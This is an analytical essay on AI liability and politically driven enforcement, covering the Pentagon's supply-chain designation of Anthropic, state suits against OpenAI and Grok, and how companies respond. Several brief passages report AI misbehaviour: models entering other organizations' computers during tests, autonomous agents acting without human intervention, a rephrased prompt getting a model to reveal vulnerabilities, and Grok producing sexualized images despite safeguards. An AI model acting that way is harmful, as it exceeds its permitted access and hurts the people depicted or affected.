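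In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that federal law require the largest developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and hire outside evaluators. It said Congress should override state law only if it enacts a regime at least that strict, and only for specific functions such as testing for catastrophic risk. Anthropic would keep other state statutes and common-law claims in force, and it said complying with the federal rules "should not itself confer immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law.

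A company could therefore pass every federal test and still lose a case in Iowa. Anthropic's position is close to the ordinary rule in American injury law, under which meeting a regulation is evidence of care but not conclusive. The usual objection is that a company that passes has done what the government asked, and a jury should not be able to change the standard afterwards. But the proposed federal tests would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, while most of the states' claims concern teenagers, bad advice and advertising. Passing a test for help with biological weapons reveals little about whether a chatbot will encourage a child's self-harm, so there is no obvious reason it should protect the company from a suit over the child.

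## Enforcement that follows politics

Consumer-protection statutes are broad enough to give an attorney general a plausible case against almost any large AI developer, so an official who dislikes a company's politics rarely has to invent a violation. The Constitution forbids officials to use their powers to punish speech, but the company has to prove that they did. In 2026, two federal courts considered the same dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic and disagreed about whether Anthropic had proved retaliation.

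### What a company has to prove

The test for selective prosecution comes from *United States v. Armstrong* (1996). Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles had charged several Black men with dealing crack cocaine. The public defender's office pointed out that the defendant was Black in all 24 such cases it had closed in 1991. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough even to let the men see the prosecutors' files. A defendant must show that the government did not prosecute similar people who had committed the same offense, and that prosecutors had an improper motive, such as race, religion or a wish to punish the exercise of a constitutional right. Courts presume that prosecutors acted properly unless there is clear evidence that they did not.

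*Wayte v. United States* (1985) applied the same test to the prosecution of men who had failed to register for a possible draft. Hundreds of thousands had not registered, but the government prosecuted only a handful, who had reported themselves or been reported by others. David Wayte had written to officials to announce his refusal, and most of the others prosecuted were open protesters too. The Court upheld his prosecution because he could not show that officials had chosen him for protesting. Their knowledge that the policy would fall mainly on protesters was not enough.

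A company can instead claim that officials retaliated against it for its speech. It must show that the speech was protected, that the government's action was serious enough to discourage a person from speaking, and that the speech prompted the action. The leading recent example is *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, reported in November 2023 that advertisements on X, Elon Musk's social network, appeared beside pro-Nazi posts. X sued the group on November 20, and Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation the same day under the state's consumer-protection statute. He called Media Matters a "radical anti-free speech organization" and demanded a wide range of its records.

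The court upheld an order that stopped the investigation. According to Courthouse News, Judge Harry Edwards found "uncontested evidence" that Media Matters was the target of a "government campaign of retaliation". The evidence was unusually good because Paxton had announced his opinion of the group in a press release, and Media Matters sells nothing to Texans that would make it an obvious target for a consumer-protection case. Regulatory Oversight, a law firm's blog, notes that the court was willing to hear a case in Washington against a Texas official.

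Even this kind of evidence does not persuade every judge. The FTC later demanded documents from Media Matters about its efforts to label online content as misinformation or hate speech, and a trial judge blocked that demand too. Today's General Counsel's *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight* reports that two appeals judges left the block in place, but a third, Justin Walker, called the evidence of retaliation "sparse".

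An AI developer would usually have a harder time than Media Matters because it has probably, or at least arguably, broken some law. Suppose 40 companies advertise chatbots as safe for teenagers after little testing, and an attorney general can afford to sue two. The official can always point to some difference between those two and the 38 similar companies, such as more users, a worse injury or better evidence, and courts accept these as proper reasons. Even if the official picked a company for criticizing the governor, the state can answer a retaliation claim by saying that it would have sued over the violation anyway.

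The Supreme Court added another obstacle for criminal cases in *Hartman v. Moore* (2006), which held that people who sue over a retaliatory prosecution must show there was no probable cause to charge them. Probable cause nearly always exists under a law that most of an industry breaks. Most suits against AI developers are civil, and it is less clear that the rule covers retaliatory civil suits.

A law that officials have hardly ever used creates the opposite difficulty, because there is no record of how they treated anyone else. Anthropic faced this difficulty.

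### A procurement power

The Pentagon acted against Anthropic under two statutes that govern what the government buys. Neither statute imposes fines or compensation, and the government can exclude a company that has broken no rule. Anthropic therefore stood to lose business, but it had no latent liability to reduce.

Congress passed the older statute, section 3252 of the military code, in 2010 because it worried that foreign-made components left the Pentagon's systems open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as "sabotage or subversion" by foreign intelligence, terrorists or other hostile elements. The newer statute, section 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers federal agencies generally. Before Anthropic's case, Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, knew of only one publicly reported use of these powers,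 in September 2025.

The differences in wording decided the two cases:

| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
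| Advance notice to the company | Not required by the statute | Required, unless the need is urgent |
| Where the company can sue | A federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Upheld (September 25, 2026) |

Under both, the official must state in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

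### The dispute over weapons and surveillance

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Northern District of California's August 2026 ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* describes a good relationship. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Throughout that time, Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself.

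In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on the use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to give up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet run autonomous weapons reliably, and that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

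On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what national defense needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is a danger and the other that it is indispensable.

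Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth accused it of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with it. The formal designations followed on March 3. Anthropic received its letter on March 4. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

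More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its Pentagon-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### Why the California court found retaliation

Anthropic sued in California over Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under section 3252. Judge Rita Lin blocked all three in March and on August 27 ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

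Under the test Lin applied, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a "substantial motivating factor" in the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same regardless of that speech. Lin relied on the posts by Trump and Hegseth and on the Pentagon's own paperwork. A four-page memorandum by Michael contained the whole official rationale. He wrote that Anthropic had gone from a manageable business problem to an unacceptable threat partly because it was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

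The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term in silence. Lin did not believe this. The restrictions had been in force for two years without any official calling them a security risk, and the government kept negotiating after it had supposedly found the company too dangerous to use. Its lawyers also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed, a risk that accepting the new terms would not have removed. By the spring, other agencies were working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Lin wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" and concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company.

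Lin also held that section 3252 did not fit Anthropic, because it concerns covert sabotage by an adversary and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The Pentagon had offered no reasoning about less intrusive measures, such as buying from another company. Its lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to forbid contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, which no one had asked her to do.

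### Why the appeals court upheld the other designation

Anthropic had to challenge the designation under section 4713 separately, in the D.C. Circuit. In April that court refused to suspend it, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the conduct of an active war. On September 25 it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

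Katsas read the statute's words in their ordinary dictionary senses, in which to "manipulate" a product is to arrange or control it skillfully and to "deny" a function is to decline to allow it. On that reading, because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, there is a risk that it will manipulate Claude to deny the Pentagon something it wants. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court's view that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic argued that it has no remote switch to turn Claude off. Katsas answered that the company shapes every new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot rely on models "trapped in amber".

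The majority also gave weight to two incidents that had mattered little in California. In the first, Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. In the second, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which news reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, by American forces. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to that use.

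On the First Amendment, the majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy is protected and that the exclusion harmed it, but found no causal connection between the two. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the argument, which rests on timing. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a large contract. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. The Pentagon acted against Anthropic only when the company rejected the contract term. Katsas acknowledged Hegseth's "pungent statements" but read them as complaints about the refusal.

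Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute and so did not reach the question of speech. She argued that "manipulate", which is listed with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", covers only "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Otherwise, she argued, any supplier that enforces its own contract becomes a security risk, and the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, makes the same objection on behalf of other contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

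The two courts disagreed partly because they looked at timing differently. Katsas compared 2026 with the years when Anthropic advocated limits in general and suffered no harm. Lin compared a public refusal with a private one. Amodei's statement of February 26 both rejected the term and criticized the Pentagon's position, so the dates alone cannot show which of the two provoked Hegseth. A company that refused the same term quietly would be a useful comparison, but Hegseth told Amodei that no other supplier had raised such concerns.

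Katsas's explanation is plausible for the decision to stop using Claude in military systems, since a buyer that expects the next version to refuse its orders has reason to change suppliers. It is much less plausible for the attempt to cut Anthropic off from every company that deals with the military. That attempt had nothing to do with whether Claude would obey. It is hard to explain except as punishment, and even the government's lawyers did not defend it.

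### Two rulings, both in force

MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports the government's argument that the two designations were "distinct agency actions". The majority agreed, and had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. The California ruling therefore protects Anthropic's sales to other agencies, but the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it.

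On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words show which threats it had in mind. Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects one because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

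If the majority's reading survives, the Pentagon can use section 4713 against almost any software supplier that limits what its product will do. This discourages suppliers from taking precautions, the reverse of the incentive that deterrence theory looks for. Anthropic's restrictions were a precaution against two dangerous uses, and keeping them led to the penalty.

### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

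State officials can apply political pressure more easily, because a letter takes little time or money. In July 2025 Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after a conservative group asked several chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism and some put Trump last. Bailey suggested that this might be a deceptive business practice under Missouri's consumer-protection statute, and demanded internal records about how the companies shape their chatbots' answers. He wrote to Microsoft even though its chatbot had declined to produce a ranking.

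In principle, this is the same theory Arizona later used against OpenAI. A company that sells a chatbot as neutral and secretly skews its answers has misled its customers. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, and a state cannot prove an opinion false. The Supreme Court had also held a year earlier, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, that governments may not force private companies to change the balance of views they present.

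Bailey could have an effect without winning in court. A company that receives such a demand has to pay lawyers, search its files and consider whether a different answer would have avoided the trouble. Media Matters fought a similar demand under the Texas statute and won, but a company with thousands of customers in Missouri and much other business with the state's attorney general may prefer to adjust the answer. Bailey left office two months later to help run the FBI.

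### The FTC and Rytr

The FTC's case against Rytr shows that a change of government can also cancel enforcement. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could turn a few words into a detailed product review containing facts the user had never supplied. In 2024 the commission, then controlled by Democrats, accused Rytr of giving people the means to deceive others and barred it from selling any service that writes reviews. Two Republican commissioners dissented, partly because the FTC had not shown that anyone had published a false review written with the tool.

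One of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, became chair in January 2025. That summer, the Trump administration told the agency in its AI plan to review earlier orders for burdens on AI innovation. In December the commission set the order aside, reasoning that the original complaint had not established a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation.

The commission probably did not end its order against Rytr as a favor to the company, which was small and had no known political importance. Ferguson had made the same legal argument when he was in the minority, and his commission completed another case from the same 2024 campaign, against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". The commission had changed its reading of the law, but the change still affected companies. The order was meant to last 20 years and lasted one, and any competitor that had dropped a similar feature to be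 safe had given up sales for nothing.

### Do the parties choose different targets?

If politics decides whom officials pursue, then the party of the official should predict the target. The record against OpenAI in 2026 looks partisan at first:

| Action against OpenAI | Republican attorneys general | Democratic attorneys general |
|---|---|---|
| Florida's suit, June | 1 | 0 |
| Inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion, August | 15 | 0 |
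| Eight coordinated suits, October | 7 | 1 |
| California's suit, November | 0 | 1 |

The only Democrat in October was Kris Mayes of Arizona. Attorneys general do not join such actions at random, because they tend to organize them through colleagues they already work with, who are mostly from the same party. Republicans hold 27 of the 50 state offices, so if states had joined at random, the chance of at least seven Republicans out of eight would be about 4 percent, and the chance of fifteen out of fifteen in August would be less than one in 100,000. Zweifel-Keegan sees the suits as part of a trend in which Republican attorneys general sue technology platforms, especially over children.

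Choosing OpenAI also fits badly with a political motive. By 2026 Trump and his defense secretary were denouncing Anthropic, while OpenAI had announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a political committee that supports Trump. Republican officials trying to please the White House would have started with Anthropic, which had also disclosed that its models had entered other organizations' systems. Instead they went after OpenAI, which had by far the most teenage users and the most serious known injuries, and a Democrat in California did the same a month later. The 40 attorneys general who intervened in Character.AI's bankruptcy came from both parties. The FTC, under a Republican chair, sent its October demands to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

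The treatment of Grok, Musk's chatbot, somewhat supports the other side. Musk was the largest donor to Trump's 2024 campaign. In January 2026, Grok produced large numbers of sexualized images of real women, and some of children, at the request of X users. Among officials who later sued OpenAI, California's Rob Bonta and Arizona's Mayes, both Democrats, opened formal investigations of Musk's company, and Bonta also ordered it to stop. Florida's James Uthmeier was reportedly in discussions with X about protecting children. Thirty-five attorneys general from both parties signed a letter demanding that the company do more.

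The two Democrats used formal powers against both companies. Uthmeier used them against OpenAI but negotiated with Musk's company, even though sexual images of children are as clear a harm as anything in his complaint. The companies' different conduct may explain part of this. Musk's company restricted the feature within weeks, and OpenAI's case in Florida involved a mass shooting at a state university. One official's softer approach is weak evidence of favoritism, but it is in the direction the selective-enforcement hypothesis predicts.

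### Enforcing the law as written

Officials reply that they enforce the law as written. The government told Lin that "no speech or expressive conduct is at issue" and that Anthropic had simply refused a term that every supplier had to accept. Katsas accepted this and read the breadth of section 4713 as Congress's choice. The FTC set aside the Rytr order, saying the statute did not support it. State attorneys general can say that deceiving consumers has been illegal for decades, and that declining to sue a company because of who its enemies are would also be political.

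The reply is convincing where a law is clear and somebody without a political stake has reached the same conclusion. Paxton, for example, is a partisan official, but before he brought his biometric suit against Meta, private plaintiffs in Illinois had already won a settlement over the same feature. The reply is much less convincing where the law is vague, because the wording does little to limit the official's choice. An official can apply a ban on "deceptive" practices to a chatbot's ranking of presidents, or a ban on "manipulation" to an ordinary license term.

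### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock-market listing on October 26, 2026. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company warns that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers may delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. It also warns that its advocacy may draw enforcement that "similarly-situated competitors" do not face.

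The phrase closely follows the language of selective-prosecution law. It is not evidence that such enforcement has happened, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus. Investors can sue them for omitting one, under securities laws that are themselves broad and old.

Anthropic may have had a recent episode in mind. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and had taken the result to the White House. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also sells competing models. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, would reveal the same information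 without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability normal in any model that writes secure code.

If they are right, the government restricted one company for something its competitors' products also did, which is the first half of the *Armstrong* test. The second half is missing because nothing in the reports shows that Anthropic's politics prompted the restriction, and a complaint from Amazon is a simpler explanation. Hegseth nevertheless welcomed the restriction two days later as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon "forever". An investor estimating the company's legal risk would have to guess how often enforcement will coincide with officials' political hostility.

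## What companies did in response

A company that expects to pay under an old law can make its product safer or withdraw it. It can also shift the cost to customers or insurers, lobby for a weaker law, or carry on and treat the payments as a business expense. AI developers have done all of these, and the date of each decision helps show whether a law caused it.

### Facebook's billion face templates

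On November 2, 2021, Facebook announced that it would end automatic face tagging and delete more than a billion face templates, the stored measurements it used to recognize people. More than a third of its daily users had the feature turned on. EFF notes that this came months after the company agreed to pay $650 million in Illinois. Texas sued the following February, so its suit cannot have caused the change. The state later collected $1.4 billion over the discontinued feature.

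The Illinois suit is a plausible cause of Facebook's decision to shut down its face recognition system, but there are others. In July 2019, as part of a $5 billion privacy settlement, the FTC ordered Facebook to get clear consent before using face recognition in ways it had not disclosed. In August the Ninth Circuit let the Illinois class action go ahead, and in September Facebook began moving users to a face recognition setting that was off by default. When the company announced the shutdown in November 2021, it was also dealing with a scandal over internal research leaked by a former employee, Frances Haugen, and had renamed itself Meta five days earlier. The company cited public concern about the technology and the lack of clear rules.

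Facebook ended face tagging everywhere rather than only in Illinois, including in states where users had no biometric law to sue under, so its reputation and the federal order probably mattered too. It also kept DeepFace, the model behind the feature. The Illinois act clearly regulates stored templates, but whether it covers a model trained on faces is much less clear. Deleting the templates therefore removed most of the legal risk while letting Facebook keep most of the technology.

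### Features withheld from Illinois and Texas

Better evidence of deterrence comes from features that companies offered in most of the country but not in the states with biometric laws.

| Date | Decision | Legal background |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Google withholds a feature that matches selfies with museum portraits from Illinois and Texas | Users had sued Google in Illinois in 2016, but Texas had never enforced its act |
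| May 2022 | Meta removes face filters in Illinois and Texas | Texas had sued Meta three months earlier |
| October 2024 | Meta plans a trial of face recognition against scam advertisements that leaves out Illinois and Texas | Meta had settled with Texas three months earlier |
| December 2025 | Amazon's Ring adds face recognition to its doorbell cameras, but not in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon | Google had settled with Texas seven months earlier |

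The laws are the most likely reason for the exceptions, because bad publicity would have affected these products in every state. Everalbum, the photo app that the FTC later pursued, similarly at first gave a choice about face recognition only to users in places with biometric laws.

Google left a novelty feature out of Texas in 2018, four years before the state first sued anyone under its biometric privacy law. Google's lawyers apparently took the law seriously even though nobody had enforced it, perhaps because people in Illinois had already sued over face scans. Yet Google still offered Texans face grouping in Google Photos and face matching on its Nest display, and Texas later sued over both. The deterrence formula offers an explanation. Leaving out the novelty cost Google almost nothing, so even a small expected liability was reason enough to do it, while leaving out a major photo service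 would have cost much more. A dormant law may therefore mainly change decisions that cost a company little to change.

Meta's removal of its filters is an example of too much caution. The company said that the filters did not recognize anyone and that it was removing them to avoid "meritless and distracting litigation". It planned to bring them back and ask users for consent. The Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Zellmer* two years later suggests that the Illinois act did not cover such filters. Users in both states lost a harmless feature because the law was unclear.

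Ring's decision gave people more protection. The owner of a doorbell camera can agree to face recognition, but a neighbor or mail carrier has not agreed to anything, and nobody will collect signed releases from visitors. The drawback is that Ring owners in Illinois and Texas do not get alerts that name their visitors. Owners in Ohio get these alerts without their visitors having any say.

### Meta's return to face recognition

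Meta's withdrawal from face recognition lasted about three years. In October 2024 it announced a trial that would compare faces in suspicious advertisements with the profile pictures of celebrities, whose images scammers often use. It also tested video selfies to help locked-out users recover their accounts. Meta said it would delete the face data after a single comparison. These uses were much narrower than scanning every face in every photo. Meta extended them to Britain, the European Union and South Korea in 2025 after talking to regulators there.

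Meta's later plans were broader. In February 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the company was working on a feature for its smart glasses, known internally as Name Tag, that would tell wearers who they were looking at. An internal document proposed releasing it while the advocacy groups most likely to object were busy with other concerns. Some employees suggested this, and the document doesn't show that the company agreed. They treated the risk of opposition as something that varies with the political calendar, much as the chance of being sued varies in the deterrence formula.

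### Passing the cost to someone else

An arbitration clause sends a customer's dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and it usually comes with a waiver of class actions. Few lawyers will take a single $1,000 claim. In 2011 the U.S. Supreme Court held that states generally may not refuse to enforce such waivers in arbitration agreements. A company can reduce its expected liability by editing its terms, without changing how it handles people's data.

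Musk's AI company, which now calls itself SpaceXSI, last updated its *Terms of Service* (2026) on October 12. Under these terms, disputes with most consumers go to a court in one of two Texas counties, under Texas law. If a judge refuses to enforce that clause, the dispute goes to arbitration. Users also waive class actions as far as the law allows. Terms like these could be an obstacle for Cesar Padilla, the Illinois user trying to bring a class action over Grok and selfies. They don't prevent lawsuits by state attorneys general or by people who never used Grok but appear in sexualized images that others made with it, because neither agreed to them.

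Arbitration clauses can also backfire, because the company normally pays most of the fees and lawyers have learned to file thousands of individual claims at once. Amazon faced about 75,000 demands, mostly over recordings made by its Alexa devices, and in 2021 it dropped its arbitration clause and let customers sue. Many of those demands came from the law firm now called Keller Postman, which Texas later hired for its case against Meta. Tens of thousands of Samsung owners tried the same tactic under the Illinois biometric act, and Samsung faced more than $4 million in fees before any arbitrator had heard a claim. In 2024 the Seventh Circuit ruled that Samsung did not have to pay, because the owners had not proved that they had arbitration agreements with it.

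Some companies pass responsibility to their users. Masnick and Bode, of the technology blog Techdirt, report that Musk's AI company sued a user in July 2026 over sexual abuse images of children made with Grok, while facing lawsuits over such images itself. Musk had earlier warned that people who used Grok this way would "suffer consequences", and police have arrested several, in some cases after reports from X. Punishing these users is justified and may deter others, but it does not limit what Grok can produce.

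Since 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output of the companies' models and to cover the legal costs. These indemnities put the cost on the companies that chose the training data and can filter the output, so they may well encourage care. Makers of note-taking software tend to leave the legal burden with their customers. The plaintiffs suing Otter complain that it relies on its customers to get consent from everyone else in a meeting.

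Insurance lets a company pay a steady premium instead of an unpredictable judgment. This weakens deterrence unless the insurer insists on precautions or charges more to careless clients. In 2021 the Illinois Supreme Court held that an insurer had to defend a tanning salon against a biometric suit under an ordinary business policy. Insurers responded by excluding biometric claims from their policies, and they are now doing the same for AI. Verisk, which drafts the standard wording that many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and a few insurers have asked regulators to approve broader ones.

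These exclusions return the risk to the companies that buy and build AI. SpaceX, which acquired Musk's AI company in February 2026, told investors that it carries less insurance than many companies and in some cases none. Anthropic warned that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan. A rich developer without insurance has a stronger reason to be careful because it pays for losses itself, but victims bear any losses beyond what it owns.

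### Lobbying and the Illinois data centers

Lobbying can reduce or eliminate a liability. Illinois capped its damages in 2024, Texas exempted most AI training in 2025 and California ended most pen-register suits in 2026, all after pressure from business groups. Technology companies have now asked Illinois legislators to exempt data centers from the biometric act's notice and consent rules, according to Cities 92.9, a radio station in the state. Kouri Marshall of Chamber of Progress, the technology trade group, says that companies building AI infrastructure see Illinois as a "legal minefield".

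The evidence that the act drives investment away is thin. Gerald Maatman, a lawyer at Duane Morris who defends companies in these suits, told reporters he did not know whether decisions about investing in Illinois were directly attributable to the act, which he called "a data point" for investors. The news report that quotes him also describes developers flocking to the Chicago area for its land, electricity and fresh water, helped by state tax incentives. Much of that growth came while a company could still owe damages for every scan. Some projects may have gone elsewhere, but nobody in the report names one.

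The industry has a better argument about fairness. It says that a data center only houses the computers of companies that collect people's faces and voices. That seems right for a landlord that rents out space and power. It is less convincing for a developer that runs its own model in its own building, because the same company then operates the data center and collects the data. An exemption worded too broadly could let such a developer avoid the consent rules because its computing happens in a data center.

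### What SpaceX told investors about Grok

A warning in a prospectus is weak evidence that managers expect the event, because investors can sue over a serious omission without proving that the company meant to mislead them. A reserve for the loss is stronger evidence because it reduces reported profit. Accounting rules require one when a loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it.

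In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 1, SpaceX told investors that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carry "heightened risks", including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". It added that these modes could lead to more investigations and lawsuits, and that regulators might force it to restrict or discontinue them. SpaceX was already defending two proposed class actions over Grok's images and a suit Baltimore had brought under the city's consumer-protection ordinances.

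At the end of 2025, SpaceX had reserved $530 million for litigation across the whole group, a figure it does not break down by case. The reserve probably included little or nothing for Grok's images, because the first suits over them date from January 2026. Two older matters, both of which SpaceX is contesting, could account for more than half of it. They are a patent verdict worth $172 million with interest and a €120 million fine from the European Commission. By March 31, after several suits over Grok's images, the reserve had fallen to $399 million, perhaps because the company had paid older claims. SpaceX said it could not estimate its possible losses in other matters.

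SpaceX's AI business spent $7.7 billion on capital equipment and facilities in the first three months of 2026, so the whole legal reserve equaled less than five days of that spending.

SpaceX changed Grok only in part. In January 2026 its AI company said it had added measures to block sexualized images of real people, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery* (2026). The first suit followed within days. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and regulators in several places had opened investigations. The blocks cut off access immediately, while a judgment in an American court might be years away.

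The company also said that it stopped users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. Like the withheld features in Illinois and Texas, this ties the product's limits to local law. But a block based on the user's location can fail to protect a victim who lives elsewhere.

The measures did not work well. In February Reuters found that Grok would make sexualized pictures of people even after users said the subjects had not consented, and in April NBC News found it still publishing such images, including some of actors and pop singers. The June filing described the Spicy and Unhinged modes as features the company still offered.

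The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and X in November (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). They allege that Grok's "spicy mode" was built to produce nudity (AP, 2026, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*). New Mexico followed on December 1 with a suit that also names Musk personally. SpaceX had warned investors about such suits almost six months before Virginia and Oregon sued, so it had time to remove the mode if it thought the risk too high. It seems to have judged the mode worth more than the expected liability.

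### What Anthropic told investors about its agents

Anthropic devoted about twice as large a share of its prospectus to risk as SpaceX did. SpaceX's risk factors took up 38 of more than 250 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic's risk factors include the danger that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". A few months earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had entered other organizations' computers during tests.

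Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) describes agents designed to keep deep access to customers' systems and work on their own for days. Such an agent might delete a customer's files or send money to the wrong account, errors that can be hard to reverse. Anthropic's contracts cap what a customer can recover, but the company warned that the caps may not be "enforceable or adequate", according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. The caps also bind only customers, so they would not apply to a supplier that has no contract with Anthropic but whose database a customer's agent damages.

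Anthropic listed several legal questions that courts have not settled:

- whether the law will treat AI systems like online platforms, which section 230 protects;
- whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else, which affects whether an injured person has to prove carelessness;
- whether an agent can commit the person who uses it to a contract.

Each question affects who pays. Suppose an agent orders 10,000 chairs for an office that wanted 100. If the order binds the office, the office must pay the seller and then try to recover the money from Anthropic, subject to the cap. If the order does not bind the office, the seller bears the loss and may sue the developer, and the cap does not apply.

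In an early comment in September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson rejected the idea of agents that "break loose" on their own, according to Free Press Journal. This suggests he would hold developers or users responsible. But he also asked whether an innocent user should be liable for a result that nobody foresaw. If not, more of the liability will fall on developers.

Anthropic kept selling the agents, whose independence is much of what customers pay for. This does not show that the warnings were empty, because a company can test an agent more thoroughly, limit its permissions or monitor it more closely without withdrawing it, and outsiders will see little of that work. Product withdrawals are easier to date and count, so a list of them probably understates how much more careful liability makes companies. It is also hard to tell how much of Anthropic's safety work comes from fear of lawsuits, because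 the company was founded partly to do such work.

### Settlements compared with revenue

The largest biometric settlements look small beside the defendants' income. The Google rows use the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet.

| Settlement | Sum | Revenue that year | Share | Time needed to take in that much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Illinois, 2021 | $650 million | $118 billion | 0.55% | 2 days |
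| Google, Illinois, 2022 | $100 million | $283 billion | 0.04% | 3 hours |
| Meta, Texas, 2024 | $1.4 billion | $165 billion | 0.85% | 3 days |
| Google, Texas, 2025 | $1.375 billion | $403 billion | 0.34% | 30 hours |

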